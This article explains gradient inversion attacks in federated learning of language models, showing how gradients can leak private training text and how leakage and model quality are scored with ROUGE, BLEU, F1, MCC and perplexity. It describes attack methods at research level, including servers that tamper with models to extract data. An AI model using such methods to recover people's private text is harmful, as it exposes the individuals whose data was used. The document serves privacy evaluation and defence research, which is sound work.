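# Measuring privacy against utility in collaborative language model training: text reconstruction, F1 and perplexity

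## What can leak when several parties train one language model together?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them and sends back an updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people type passwords and private messages on phone keyboards, and the same text is useful for training a model that predicts the next word. Hospitals and banks also hold records that are useful for training but private.

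Clients keep their raw text and send only changes to the model, but they compute those changes from the text, so someone who sees the changes can try to reconstruct it. For some years, many people thought that keeping the raw text on the client was enough protection. Clients can make reconstruction harder by adding noise to the changes or otherwise altering them, though this usually makes the model worse. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both how much text an attacker can still recover and how good the model still is.

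### What a client computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These rows form the embedding matrix, which has $|V| \times d$ entries for a vocabulary of size $|V|$ and rows of length $d$. For each sentence, the model looks up the row for each token and passes those rows through its layers.

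Models of the GPT or Llama type train by guessing the next token. At each position the model turns the tokens so far into a vector, and an output layer turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss measures how badly the guesses went:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the actual next tokens. A model that classifies sentences has a similar loss, with the correct class in place of the next token.

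The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, has one number for each parameter, which measures how steeply the loss on a particular batch of text rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss on that batch.

### One round of training

In the simplest form of federated learning, FedSGD, the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to $K$ clients. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples. It computes $g_k$, the average gradient on its data, and sends it back. The server then updates the model:

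$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. In McMahan and colleagues' version, $g_k$ covers all the client's data, but papers on attacks mostly compute it on one small batch, which is easier to attack.

FedAvg saves communication by having each client take several local steps per round and send its changed weights instead of a gradient. A client with $n_k$ examples that makes $E$ passes over them in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps per round, and one pass in a single batch is equivalent to FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD. The difference also matters to an observer, because the server knows the exact parameters at which a FedSGD gradient was computed, whereas a FedAvg change adds up gradients at intermediate parameters that only the client had.

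Authors do not always distinguish FedAvg from FedSGD. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) calls its setting FedAvg, but the server averages one raw gradient per client, which is FedSGD in the original sense. It is worth checking what the clients sent before comparing two results.

### Five words and their rows

Suppose a client's batch is the single sentence "Anna stopped taking her lithium", with each word one token, and suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 entries. To compute the loss the model looks up five rows of the embedding matrix. The row for "aspirin" plays no part. Change it by any amount and the loss stays where it was, so its gradient is exactly zero. In general, for the row $E_v$ of token $v$,

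$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i:\,x_i = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that enters the model at position $i$. If $v$ is not in the text, the sum is empty. An observer only has to go through the 50,000 rows, keep those that are not all zeros, and look up the words they belong to.

The gradient of a language model's input embeddings can reveal which words a party trained on, because only those words have nonzero rows. McMahan and colleagues noted a version of this in a footnote, and Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) built attacks on it in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. The observer gets a set of words with no order, and a word that occurs twice still has only one row. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) called such leakage "shallow" for that reason in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Even so, a set containing "Anna" and "lithium"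 could suggest that Anna takes lithium.

Melis and colleagues had two parties train a model together on Yelp reviews of health care. One party, acting as the attacker, tested whether a review it already had was in the other's data by checking whether all the review's words appeared in one batch's word set. The test never missed a review that was there. Its precision, the share of positive answers that were right, fell from 0.92 with 32 reviews in a batch to 0.62 with 512, because the word set of a large batch also covers many reviews that are not in it. The attacker could also use the word sets to tell almost perfectly what kind of doctor a review was about.

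The example depends on the model and how it is trained. In next-word training the last token is only ever a target, so in the bare five-word sentence "lithium" gets no gradient in the input table. This offers little protection, because "lithium" becomes an input if a full stop follows it. Shrikanth and colleagues show that, even without a full stop, the output layer's row for a word carries a trace of the text before it.

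Many models also use one table for both input and output, which is called tying. According to *AF-Muon* (Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues, 2026), the input lookup in a tied model contributes gradient only to the rows of words in the text, but the output layer assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, so the rows of absent words are usually no longer zero. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a paper on more compact embedding tables, reports that Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 tie the two tables, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep them separate. Tying makes it harder, but not impossible, to recover which words were in the text. Shrikanth and colleagues take the rows with the largest gradients and solve for which of them acted as inputs, and they expect this to find most of the true words along with some false ones.

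The example fails when clients do not train the embeddings. In LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, the original weights stay fixed and clients train small added matrices. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that clients then send gradients only for the added matrices, so there are no embedding rows to inspect. They still recover private data in this setting by using a server that tampers with the model.

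### Searching for the text

Getting whole sentences back takes a search. The attacker has the model, so it can compute the gradient of any text it cares to try. It looks for the batch $B$ whose gradient comes closest to the one it observed from the private batch $B^*$:

$$\hat{B} = \arg\min_{B}\; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta L(B),\, \nabla_\theta L(B^*)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a distance measure, for instance the sum of squared differences. This is the gradient inversion problem as Zhu and colleagues formulated it in 2019. Their attack starts with random vectors in place of the word embeddings, computes the gradient they produce, adjusts the vectors to reduce the distance, and repeats. Finally, it replaces each vector with the nearest row of the embedding matrix. They tested the attack on BERT, a mid-sized model that learns by filling in hidden words, using sentences from a conference website.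 After 20 steps, one reconstruction contained the phrase "annual conference" among unrelated words, and after 30 it was nearly the full sentence.

Text is harder to recover from gradients than images are. An image is still recognizable if its pixels are slightly off, but words are discrete, so a guess can't be slightly off in the same way. Word order is also hard to recover because the gradient depends much more on which tokens are present than on their positions. Later attacks therefore add a search over word orders or use a language model to favor fluent candidates.

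Researchers can check reconstructed text against the original, but a real attacker doesn't have the original and can only take a close match between gradients as evidence that the text is right.

### Who is attacking, and what they know

Most experiments assume an honest-but-curious server. It sends out the true model and combines the updates as the protocol requires, but it also tries to reconstruct the clients' text from what it receives. In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker has the client's gradient and the model parameters, including the vocabulary and the embedding matrix, and can inspect them in any round of training. An eavesdropper on the connection between server and client has the same information.

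Some experiments also give the attacker the correct labels of the private examples and the exact length of each sentence. Researchers usually justify this by saying that an attacker could try all the combinations. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) object that the number of combinations becomes enormous as batches grow. Their threat model gives the attacker neither labels nor lengths. Their main comparison with earlier attacks still provides both, to keep it fair, but they also run a separate test without them.

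A malicious server alters the model it sends to clients so that their gradients leak more. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on inverting the gradients of language models, notes that such attacks can extract much more, but that clients who audit the model or the protocol may catch them, which is the usual reason for setting these attacks aside.

Leakage to other clients deserves more attention than it usually gets, because each client receives the model before and after a round. A client that knows the learning rate can use the difference between the two versions to calculate the average gradient, then remove its own share to get the average over everyone else. With many clients, this average mixes gradients from many people's text, but Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly in some tests. With only two clients, each can recover the other's full gradient.

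### Why regulators do not take the method's word for it

*Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) is a joint paper by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It notes that with federated learning, clients share less data and a single breach is unlikely to expose everyone's, but it warns against assuming that the exchanged updates are anonymous. The organisation in charge must assess during design whether someone could extract information about a person from the gradients or weights, and add safeguards if so. A British government blog post, RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), likewise advises organisations to assess the risk of an attacker observing gradients or a single client's update.

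What can leak matters legally because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not cover anonymous data. What counts as anonymous is still under discussion. According to Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026), the European Data Protection Board put draft guidelines on anonymisation out for consultation in July 2026.

The joint paper describes a technology and is not an official policy position. In it, the regulators expect that reconstruction from gradients will not be straightforward and in most cases may not be possible, which may be too optimistic for text. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a recent attack on undefended gradients from GPT-2 and three Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The recovered text scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect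 match. Each gradient came from a single sentence of fewer than 30 words, which made the attack easier. The regulators were writing about federated learning in general, where batches are often larger and the data need not be text, so their expectation and this result can both be right. But a client that sends gradients on short texts one at a time can't count on reconstruction being difficult.

### Two experiments for every defense

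A client that sends its exact gradient contributes all it can to training but may leak its text. Sending only zeros would leak nothing, but the client would then contribute nothing. Every defense worth considering falls between these extremes, so an evaluation needs one experiment to measure leakage and another to measure utility.

To measure privacy, researchers compute gradients on private sentences with a defense switched on, run an attack that tries to reconstruct the sentences from those gradients, and score the output against the originals, usually with ROUGE. To measure utility, they train a model under the same defense and score it on text it has not seen. For a classifier they usually use F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For a model that writes text they usually use perplexity, the exponential of the average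 loss per token, where lower is better.

Both experiments need an undefended baseline, in which the same model is trained and attacked without any defense. Otherwise, a low recovery score may only reflect a weak attack, and a poor F1 may only reflect a hard task. Most defenses also have an adjustable setting, such as the amount of noise to add, and each value of that setting is an operating point. The two scores should be paired only if they were measured at the same operating point.

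To test the attack, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew 64 sentences from each dataset and computed a separate gradient for each one. They kept the embeddings trainable, turned off dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training), and gave the attacker the labels and lengths. For the training experiments, they used between 1,000 and 10,000 examples per dataset, kept a fifth of them for testing, and trained in batches of 32. They tested every model on unaltered text, including the models trained on altered text.

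The attacks used a batch size of 1, while training used 32. The small batch was chosen because it is the hardest case for the defender, which is a reasonable way to stress a defense. But the privacy score therefore describes something close to a worst case, while the quality score describes ordinary training. The two setups differ even more for the Llama models, which were trained through LoRA with dropout on. Together, the two scores don't describe any single federated system with one batch size and one way of fine-tuning.

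## How is recovered text scored?

Researchers usually score recovered text with ROUGE, a family of overlap measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. A high score is good for a summary but bad for a defense, because it means the attacker recovered much of the text.

In 2024 Feng and colleagues attacked BERT with a batch of two sentences, one of which was "mary is shorter than five feet". An older attack called LAMP returned "shorter than mary is ? mary". Ignoring punctuation, the original has six words and LAMP's output has five.

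Suppose the two texts share $m$ units, where a unit is a word or a pair of neighboring words, and the original has $o$ units and the recovered text $r$. Precision, $P = m/r$, is the share of the recovered text that is right. Recall, $R = m/o$, is the share of the original that came back. Papers on gradient inversion usually report the harmonic mean of the two, the F-score:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{o+r}$$

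Researchers also use F1 to grade classifiers, but here it measures leakage, not the quality of the model.

| Score | Matches | In the original | In the recovered text | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 4: mary, is, shorter, than | 6 | 5 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 2: mary is, shorter than | 5 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L (longest common subsequence) | 2: mary is, or shorter than | 6 | 5 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

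The attack returned "mary" twice, but the original has it once, so it counts as one match. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here that is either "mary is" or "shorter than", but not both, because the attack swapped them. Every word in such a series is also a single-word match, so ROUGE-L cannot exceed ROUGE-1 on the same pair of texts.

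Attacks can rank differently on the three scores. On the same sentence, another attack, TAG, returned "feet than .eth mary is shorter". By the same arithmetic, this scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and 0.50 on ROUGE-L, both higher than LAMP's output, because it contains more of the correct words and a longer sequence of them in the right order. Its ROUGE-2 score is slightly lower, at 0.40, because LAMP's output has as many correct word pairs in a shorter text.

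### Position, phrases and meaning

Several other scores are in use, and they differ mainly in how much word order matters.

Bag-of-words precision and recall compare the texts as sets of distinct words. All four distinct words in LAMP's output are in the original, which has six, so its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 4/6, or 0.67. Gupta and colleagues compute these scores on the tokens of a whole batch, before trying to build sentences. It helps to have both numbers, because at one noise level their attack found only 17% of the batch's tokens, but 88% of the tokens it returned were right, so the attacker would have had a short, mostly correct list of words.

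Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the recovered token equals the original one. LAMP's output scores zero because every word is in the wrong place. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, compared TAG with their own attack, which trains a network to predict text directly from gradients. On 1,000 grammar-test sentences, TAG had a ROUGE-1 of 51 out of 100 and a token accuracy of 8%, compared with 65 and 62% for the trained network. The ROUGE-1 scores are fairly close, although TAG mostly returned scrambled words. A one-place shift can also reduce token accuracy to zero. If an attack returns "so mary is shorter than five", each word is one place too late, but ROUGE-L is still 0.83.

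Exact match is the share of sentences recovered in full. It is the easiest score to interpret and the strictest, since a sentence with "a" in place of "the" scores the same as one that wasn't recovered at all. It also depends on which differences the researchers ignore. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, lowercase both texts and collapse extra spaces but keep punctuation, so one missing comma makes a sentence fail.

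BLEU comes from machine translation. It combines the precision $p_n$ of word sequences of length one to four, and multiplies the result by a penalty $b$ for output that is shorter than the original:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad b = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{\,1-o/r}\right)$$

Here $o$ and $r$ are the lengths of the texts in words. A high BLEU score requires whole phrases to be recovered intact. No three-word sequence in LAMP's output occurs in the original, so $p_3$ and the whole score are zero. Many programs add a small number to avoid such zeros, and others pool the counts over all sentences before computing the score, so two BLEU figures may not be comparable.

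METEOR weights recall much more heavily than precision and accepts word stems and synonyms as matches:

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\,(1-\text{penalty})$$

In the original version of METEOR, the penalty is half the cube of the ratio of unbroken runs to matched words. LAMP's output has two runs ("shorter than" and "mary is") and four matched words, so the penalty is 0.06 and the METEOR score is 0.64. Scrambling a sentence lowers its METEOR score much less than its BLEU score.

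These scores mostly compare wording rather than meaning. If an attack returned "mary is under five feet tall", the attacker would know everything the original sentence said, yet ROUGE-1 would be 0.67, lower than the 0.73 for LAMP's scrambled output, which lost the height entirely. BERTScore tries to account for meaning by using a language model to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context, then matching tokens by how similar their vectors are. Parampottupadam and colleagues left BERTScore out because it can give credit for paraphrases, which they do not count as literal leakage. That makes sense for measuring how much text an attacker can copy, but I think it is too narrow for medical records, where a paraphrased diagnosis reveals as much as a quoted one. But BERTScore measures similarity to the original, not the recovery of specific sensitive attributes, as *How Much Do Modern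 Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a paper on recovering text from the vectors that represent it, points out.

### The name and the diagnosis

One attack on the invented sentence "Anna Weber came to the clinic on Monday and tested positive for HIV" might recover everything except the name, while another might recover only "Anna Weber HIV".

| Score | All but the name | Name and diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|
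| ROUGE-1 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| BLEU | 0.83 | 0 |
| Bag-of-words recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Token accuracy | 0 | 0.15 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

The text that scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1 could be about any patient who came in on a Monday, while the three words that score 0.38 reveal one woman's HIV status. Only token accuracy ranks the three words higher, and only because the longer text leaves out the name. If the longer text had two wrong words in place of the name, its token accuracy would be 0.85. An attack that recovered the full sentence but with "negative" instead of "positive" would also score 0.92 on ROUGE-1.

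Something similar happens with real attacks. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the original sentence is about a man who died in a plane crash in March 1959 on the way to Bangui. Their attack returned a sentence in which someone "was killed in a plane crash while en route to" Guadalcanal in April 2015. Its ROUGE-L is about 0.42, well above the 0.25 that they count as strong leakage, although the date and destination are both wrong. They also propose the named entity recovery ratio, the percentage of names, places, dates and similar items in the original that the attack recovers perfectly, which would be zero for this sentence.

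Parampottupadam and colleagues measured both kinds of recovery on medical text. In their attack, the server tampers with the model by adding a small layer that makes text easier to extract. Against a small transformer with no defenses, the attack recovered between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly, depending on the dataset, the batch size and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). To check clinical content, they had a medical language model extract 1,440 distinct terms (diagnoses, drugs, procedures and body parts) from 100 original discharge summaries, and found between 9% and 18% of those terms in the recovered text.

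Much of a discharge summary is standard wording, such as advice on climbing stairs after surgery, and an attack can recover a lot of it without revealing anything about the patient. Especially with the GPT-2 tokenizer, the attack often recovered the structure of a sentence but lost the key clinical terms. The two percentages are not directly comparable because one is a share of all sentences, including repeats, and the other is a share of distinct terms, in which a rare disease counts as much as "pain". A term also counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere in the recovered text, even if it was not attached to the right patient.

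*FedSpy-LLM* (2026), which presents a gradient inversion attack on several kinds of language model, reports entity-level F1 alongside ROUGE because word overlap may not fully capture recovered names and clinical concepts. Adding this metric is a good idea, but its values are hard to interpret. In one example, the recovered sentence is identical to the original and contains a single name, John, yet its entity F1 is 0.92. A simple count of one name could only give 0 or 1, so the score may be an average over several sentences, or the software may count more than names.

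### Overlap against other judgements

I think the best tests of overlap scores come from a neighboring problem, removing personal details from text before sharing it. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) measured how far sanitized documents were from the originals, where a larger distance suggests better protection, once with ROUGE and once with a language model that compares their meaning. For most sanitization methods, ROUGE gave the larger distance and so overstated how much private information the method had removed. Part of the gap arose because ROUGE was also used, before scoring, to match what an attacker already knew to the right document. Using a better keyword search for that step narrowed the gap but did not close it. People also rated examples to check the language model's scoring, and they agreed closely with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement).

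Searching for exact strings has the same weakness. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a study of tools that remove private details from requests to a language model, includes examples where the context identifies someone without naming them, such as a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. A small language model judged whether each of 20 texts identified its subject. It answered yes for 19 texts with no redaction, 19 after pattern-based redaction, and all 20 after another model had rephrased them. The sample is tiny and a difference of one text is noise, but the rephrasing clearly did not hide the people.

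These results apply most directly to defenses that replace words before training, and only partly to gradient inversion. A sanitizer changes words but tends to keep the meaning, so overlap scores make it look safer than it is. Text recovered from a gradient often has the right words without the original meaning, as with the plane crash, and overlap scores then overstate the leak.

### Same leak, different score

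Some choices in the scoring code change the number without changing what the attacker learns.

In the "mary" example, counting punctuation marks as words gives the original seven units and LAMP's output six, and lowers ROUGE-1 from 0.73 to 0.62. Counting special tokens raises the score. BERT adds a marker at the start and end of each sentence and pads short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have the same length. If both texts are padded to 16 tokens and the markers and padding count, ROUGE-1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Feng and colleagues leave special tokens out, which is the right choice, since an attacker gains nothing by recovering padding.

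The definition of ROUGE-L varies as well. Most papers use the F-score, but Parampottupadam and colleagues describe a recall, and *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the longer text. The plane-crash sentence has 17 words, the recovered version has 31, and their longest common subsequence has 10. ROUGE-L is therefore 0.59 as a recall, 0.42 as an F-score and 0.32 by Faustini and colleagues' formula.

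A gradient has no information about the order of sentences in a batch, so an attack that recovers every sentence perfectly may still return them in a different order. In Feng and colleagues' example, the other sentence in the batch was "was the child running to the car?", which has no word in common with the sentence about Mary. If an attack recovered both perfectly but in reverse order, comparing them by position would give a ROUGE score of zero. Feng and colleagues report that LAMP's code compares by position. In their own evaluation, they compare each original with every recovered sentence in the batch and keep the highest score.

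Keeping the highest score removes that error but can inflate results on large batches. With 128 recovered sentences, an original is more likely to resemble one of them by chance. One recovered sentence can also count for several originals. If ten reports in a batch contain "patient denies chest pain", recovering it once gives a perfect score on all ten. Pairing each recovered sentence with exactly one original would avoid the double counting.

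The name "recovery rate" can mislead because papers use it for different measures. Feng and colleagues' "recovery rate" of up to 92.9% is a ROUGE score. In *ARES* (2026), another gradient inversion paper, it is the share of a batch's examples that fall into separate bins, which are slots the attack uses to tell examples apart. This measure doesn't compare texts, so *ARES* also has separate text scores.

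### What guessing earns

Someone who never saw the gradient could guess "the of and to a" for the sentence about Anna Weber. Three of those five words appear in the 13-word sentence, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 3 / (13 + 5) = 0.33. The attack that recovered her name and diagnosis scored 0.38. ROUGE-2 separates the two a little better, with 0 for the guess and 0.14 for the attack, because guessed common words rarely form word pairs that appear in the original.

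Trained attacks make guesses like this too. Wu and colleagues note that when their network is wrong, it tends to output frequent words such as "the". For the sentence "the more does bill smoke, the more susan hates him", it returned "the richer smoke, genius the the the, hates him". This output has a ROUGE-1 of 0.53, although both names are missing and two of the five matching words are "the".

Near-random output also scores above zero. When Wu and colleagues had clients send only the sign of each gradient entry, TAG produced strings of unrelated words and years on the grammar sentences. Its token accuracy was 1.6% and its ROUGE-2 was 0.0, but its ROUGE-1 was 8.8 out of 100. A defense that lowers ROUGE-1 to about 9 may therefore have stopped the attack completely.

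The floor depends on the score, the attack and the text. Faustini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 on the grammar sentences with Decepticons, an attack in which the server tampers with the model, and increased the noise until the scores stopped falling. ROUGE-L fell from 0.69 to 0.002 and METEOR from 0.74 to 0.005. The cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent the meaning of a whole text, fell from 0.21 to 0.10. By then the attack was recovering essentially nothing, but someone who saw only the cosine figures might conclude that almost half of the leakage had survived.

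Embedding similarity can also rank datasets in the opposite order from ROUGE-L. With LAMP and no noise, Faustini and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 0.61 on the short grammar sentences and 0.07 on long film reviews, but the cosine similarities were 0.08 and 0.25. This is probably because a few film-related words can make a text resemble a film review, even if almost none of the original is recovered.

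Even without any leaked information, a guess at medical text would probably get a high score on every overlap metric, because someone who has read a few radiology reports can write plausible sentences for the next one. Researchers could estimate this baseline by scoring each recovered text against an original from a different batch.

### The worst-hit sentence

An average score can be low even when one sentence has leaked in full. Suppose a defense is tested on 64 sentences. The attack gets a ROUGE-L of 0.10 on 63 of them, which may be no better than guessing, and recovers the other word for word. The mean is 0.11, the same as if every sentence had scored 0.11 and none had leaked in full. Papers still usually report averages. Wu and colleagues, for example, average each attack's scores over 1,000 samples.

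Gupta and colleagues argue that recovering a single sentence is enough to break the privacy federated learning is meant to provide. For each batch size, they print the best recoveries from 20 batches and plot the averages separately. The best recoveries show what could happen to an unlucky client, and the averages show how much an attacker can expect to recover from a typical batch. Reporting only the best recoveries would make the attack look more reliable than it is.

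Recovered text can also be scored by counting how many sentences pass a similarity threshold. When Gupta and colleagues ran their attack 100 times on batches of 16 sentences, about 34% of the original sentences had at least one recovered version with a ROUGE-L above 0.25, but only about 7% of the 100 outputs scored that high. An attacker, who lacks the originals, would have to find about seven useful sentences among 93 poor ones. The score for the best output therefore measures how much private text the outputs contain, but an attacker may not be able to tell which text is accurate.

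Leakage also varies between training rounds, and average scores can hide this. In the radiology experiments, raising the batch size from 64 to 256 lowered the average sentence-level BLEU on discharge reports from 0.44 to 0.33, an apparent modest gain in privacy. But Parampottupadam and colleagues found that some rounds at a batch size of 256 leaked about as much as rounds at 64. The error bars didn't reveal these rounds because they showed only how much the averages varied across five repeats of the whole experiment, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The average therefore understates the leakage for a hospital whose reports were in one of those rounds.

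## How is the loss of model quality scored?

Besides F1 and perplexity, some papers report a classifier's accuracy or its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). As with ROUGE, a reader needs to know what a model that has learned nothing would score. Such a model can have an F1 anywhere from 0 to more than 0.8, depending on the test set and on which answer it tends to give. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so a model with lower perplexity is not always better.

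### Accuracy, F1 and MCC

Suppose a model sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Let $TP$ be the number of positive sentences that it labels positive, $FN$ the positive sentences that it labels negative, $FP$ the negative sentences that it labels positive, and $TN$ the negative sentences that it labels negative. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

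F1 is the same F-score as in ROUGE, now with a precision of $TP/(TP+FP)$ and a recall of $TP/(TP+FN)$:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TN$ does not appear in this formula, so F1 changes if the researchers swap the names of the two classes. MCC uses all four counts and treats both classes alike:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 when every answer is right, −1 when every answer is wrong, and 0 on average when the answers are unrelated to the correct ones. For a model that always gives the same answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

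A model that answers "positive" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $p$, the share of positive sentences in the test set. Its F1 is therefore $2p/(1+p)$, which rises with $p$ even though the model ignores its input.

| Test set | Constant answer | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, half positive | positive | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Two classes, half positive | negative | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
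| CoLA, 70.5% acceptable | acceptable | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Three equal classes | any one class | 0.33 | 0.17 (macro) | 0 |
| Ten equal classes | any one class | 0.10 | 0.02 (macro) | 0 |

CoLA is a set of 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications, labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English, and papers on gradient inversion often use it. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced it in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because accuracy and F1 favor classifiers that lean towards the larger class. They also had five linguistics PhD students label 200 of the sentences. On average the students agreed with the corpus on 86.1% of them, only about 16 points more than a classifier that always answers "acceptable" would get on the whole corpus. The students' average MCC was 0.70, while that classifier's would be 0.

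Feng and colleagues (2024) used MCC on CoLA when they tested whether dropout protects against their attack. As they raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4, the MCC of a BERT classifier fell from 0.77 to 0, and they judged the model completely dysfunctional. If the model had ended up answering "acceptable" every time, its F1 would still have been about 0.83. The starting MCC of 0.77 is high, since the majority vote of Warstadt and colleagues' students reached only 0.71, though not necessarily on the same sentences. An undefended model may therefore have little room to score above 0.77.

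### Untrained classifiers that score 0.00 and 0.70

Feng and colleagues (2026) developed GHOST, a defense that replaces the words in the training text before the client computes a gradient. To build classifiers, they added a final layer with random weights to pretrained models such as BERT and fine-tuned the whole model. They also scored each model before fine-tuning.

On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the nine untrained classifiers had accuracies between 0.47 and 0.54, about the same as guessing, but their F1 scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70. The test set has 200 sentences, of which about 107 are positive. Three of the classifiers had an accuracy of 0.47 and an F1 of 0.00, which a model would get by labeling every sentence negative. Three others had an accuracy of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70, which a model would get by labeling every sentence positive. The random weights in the last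 layer probably determined which label each model gave more often, so chance alone could change F1 by 0.70.

With more than two classes, researchers compute F1 for each class and average the scores. Macro F1 is the plain average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test set. Micro F1 instead pools the counts over all classes, and it equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. Feng and colleagues' scores on three-class tweet sentiment are consistent with macro F1. Both untrained RoBERTa models had an accuracy of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.17, and a model that gives every tweet the same label would get the same macro F1 at that accuracy. On Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics, the untrained models had F1 scores between 0.02 and 0.04.

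On the film reviews, an F1 of 0.60 is worse than the score from labelling every review "positive", but on the Yahoo questions it is close to the undefended models' scores of 0.64 to 0.67.

The floor matters most when a defense badly damages the model, because a badly trained classifier tends to default to one answer. In one variant of GHOST, Feng and colleagues picked replacement words at random from a list of candidates instead of searching for those that least disturb the model. On the film reviews, the resulting BERT classifier had an F1 of 0.70, about three-quarters of the undefended baseline's 0.93, but its accuracy was only 0.56. If 107 of the 200 test sentences were positive, these figures imply an MCC of about 0.12, compared with about 0.84 for the baseline, so the classifier had learned very little. For the same reason, the retained gain, which is the share of the improvement from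 fine-tuning that survives a defense, depends on a reliable score for the untrained model.

Small test sets also make it hard to tell close scores apart. With 200 sentences, an accuracy of 0.82 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05, so two defenses that differ by 0.03 may be equally good. The Yahoo test set had 2,000 questions, which reduces the margin to about ±0.02 at an accuracy of 0.60.

### From loss to perplexity

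Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token from next-word training.

A model with a perplexity of 11 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose evenly among 11 tokens. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1. A model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability has a loss of $\log|V|$ and a perplexity of $|V|$, the size of the vocabulary. Perplexity has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

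GPT-2, fine-tuned on sentences from the Enron emails, had a loss of 2.40 without a defense and 2.95 with GHOST, which correspond to perplexities of about 11.0 and 19.1. The 0.55 increase in loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.55} = 1.73$, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability 1.73 times smaller with GHOST.

Ratios of perplexity are safer to compare than differences when the baselines are far apart, because a given gap in loss always gives the same ratio but not the same difference. For Llama-2-7b on the same emails, perplexity rose from 3.42 to 5.64 under GHOST. This rise of 2.2 looks much milder than GPT-2's rise of 8, but the ratio of 1.65 is almost as large as GPT-2's. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023) also trained on Enron emails in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*. Their perplexity rose from 62.44 to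 87.73 under one level of differential privacy, an increase of 25 points but a ratio of only 1.41.

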